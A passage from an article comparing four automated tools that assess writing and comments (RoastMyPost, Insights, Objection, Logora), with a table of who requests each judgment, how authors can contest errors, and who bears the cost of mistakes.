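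The score may come to matter more, because Logora's plans for 2026 included letting readers whose scores stay above a threshold publish longer opinion pieces. Readers who wanted to publish these would have a reason to raise their scores by adding approved links and attracting replies, whether or not they answered anyone.

### Who asks, who can appeal and who pays for mistakes

The four tools cover very different uses of a score, from private feedback to public verdicts. This affects who has to deal with the errors:

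| Tool | Who asks for the judgment | What an author can do about an error | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoastMyPost | Usually the author | Ignore it or turn off an evaluator | The author, who loses some time |
| Insights | The newspaper | Complain to the paper, which can remove a note | The columnist, the people described and the paper |
| Objection | Anyone who pays | Appeal on limited grounds | The author, and perhaps confidential sources |
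| Logora | The publisher | Add approved sources, or hope a journalist recommends the comment | The commenter, and readers who miss a good argument |

Objection had the most formal appeals process of the four. According to Objection's *Judgments & Appeals*, an author could appeal by presenting new evidence, identifying a specific error in the reasoning, or showing a procedural fault such as a conflict of interest. During the appeal, a label on the judgment marked it as under review. An appeal was not a new hearing, and disagreeing with the conclusion was not enough. An author who thought the ranking of evidence was unfair to confidential sources would have had trouble fitting that complaint into any of the three grounds.

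Authors could not avoid judgment by declining to take part. Objection's *What Happens If The Author Doesn't Respond?* gave them 24 hours to respond, after which the investigation went ahead and their Honor Index changed whether or not they took part. Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment* said that an author who declined or failed to respond would lose by default if the objector's case was credible and strong enough, and that the public record would show that the author "chose not to participate".

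RoastMyPost doesn't need rules like these because a blogger who gets a foolish comment can ignore it. That option is more useful to an author than a formal right to appeal. Authors can't ignore public scores, so a publisher could at least let them respond before a score appears, print the response beside it, and have someone who didn't run the first assessment review any dispute.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. A blogger sees at once that a comment has missed the point, and a rival newspaper's reporter found the notes about the Klan in only a day. But a reader whose good answer ends up at the bottom of a debate may never know whether the software or the other readers put it there.
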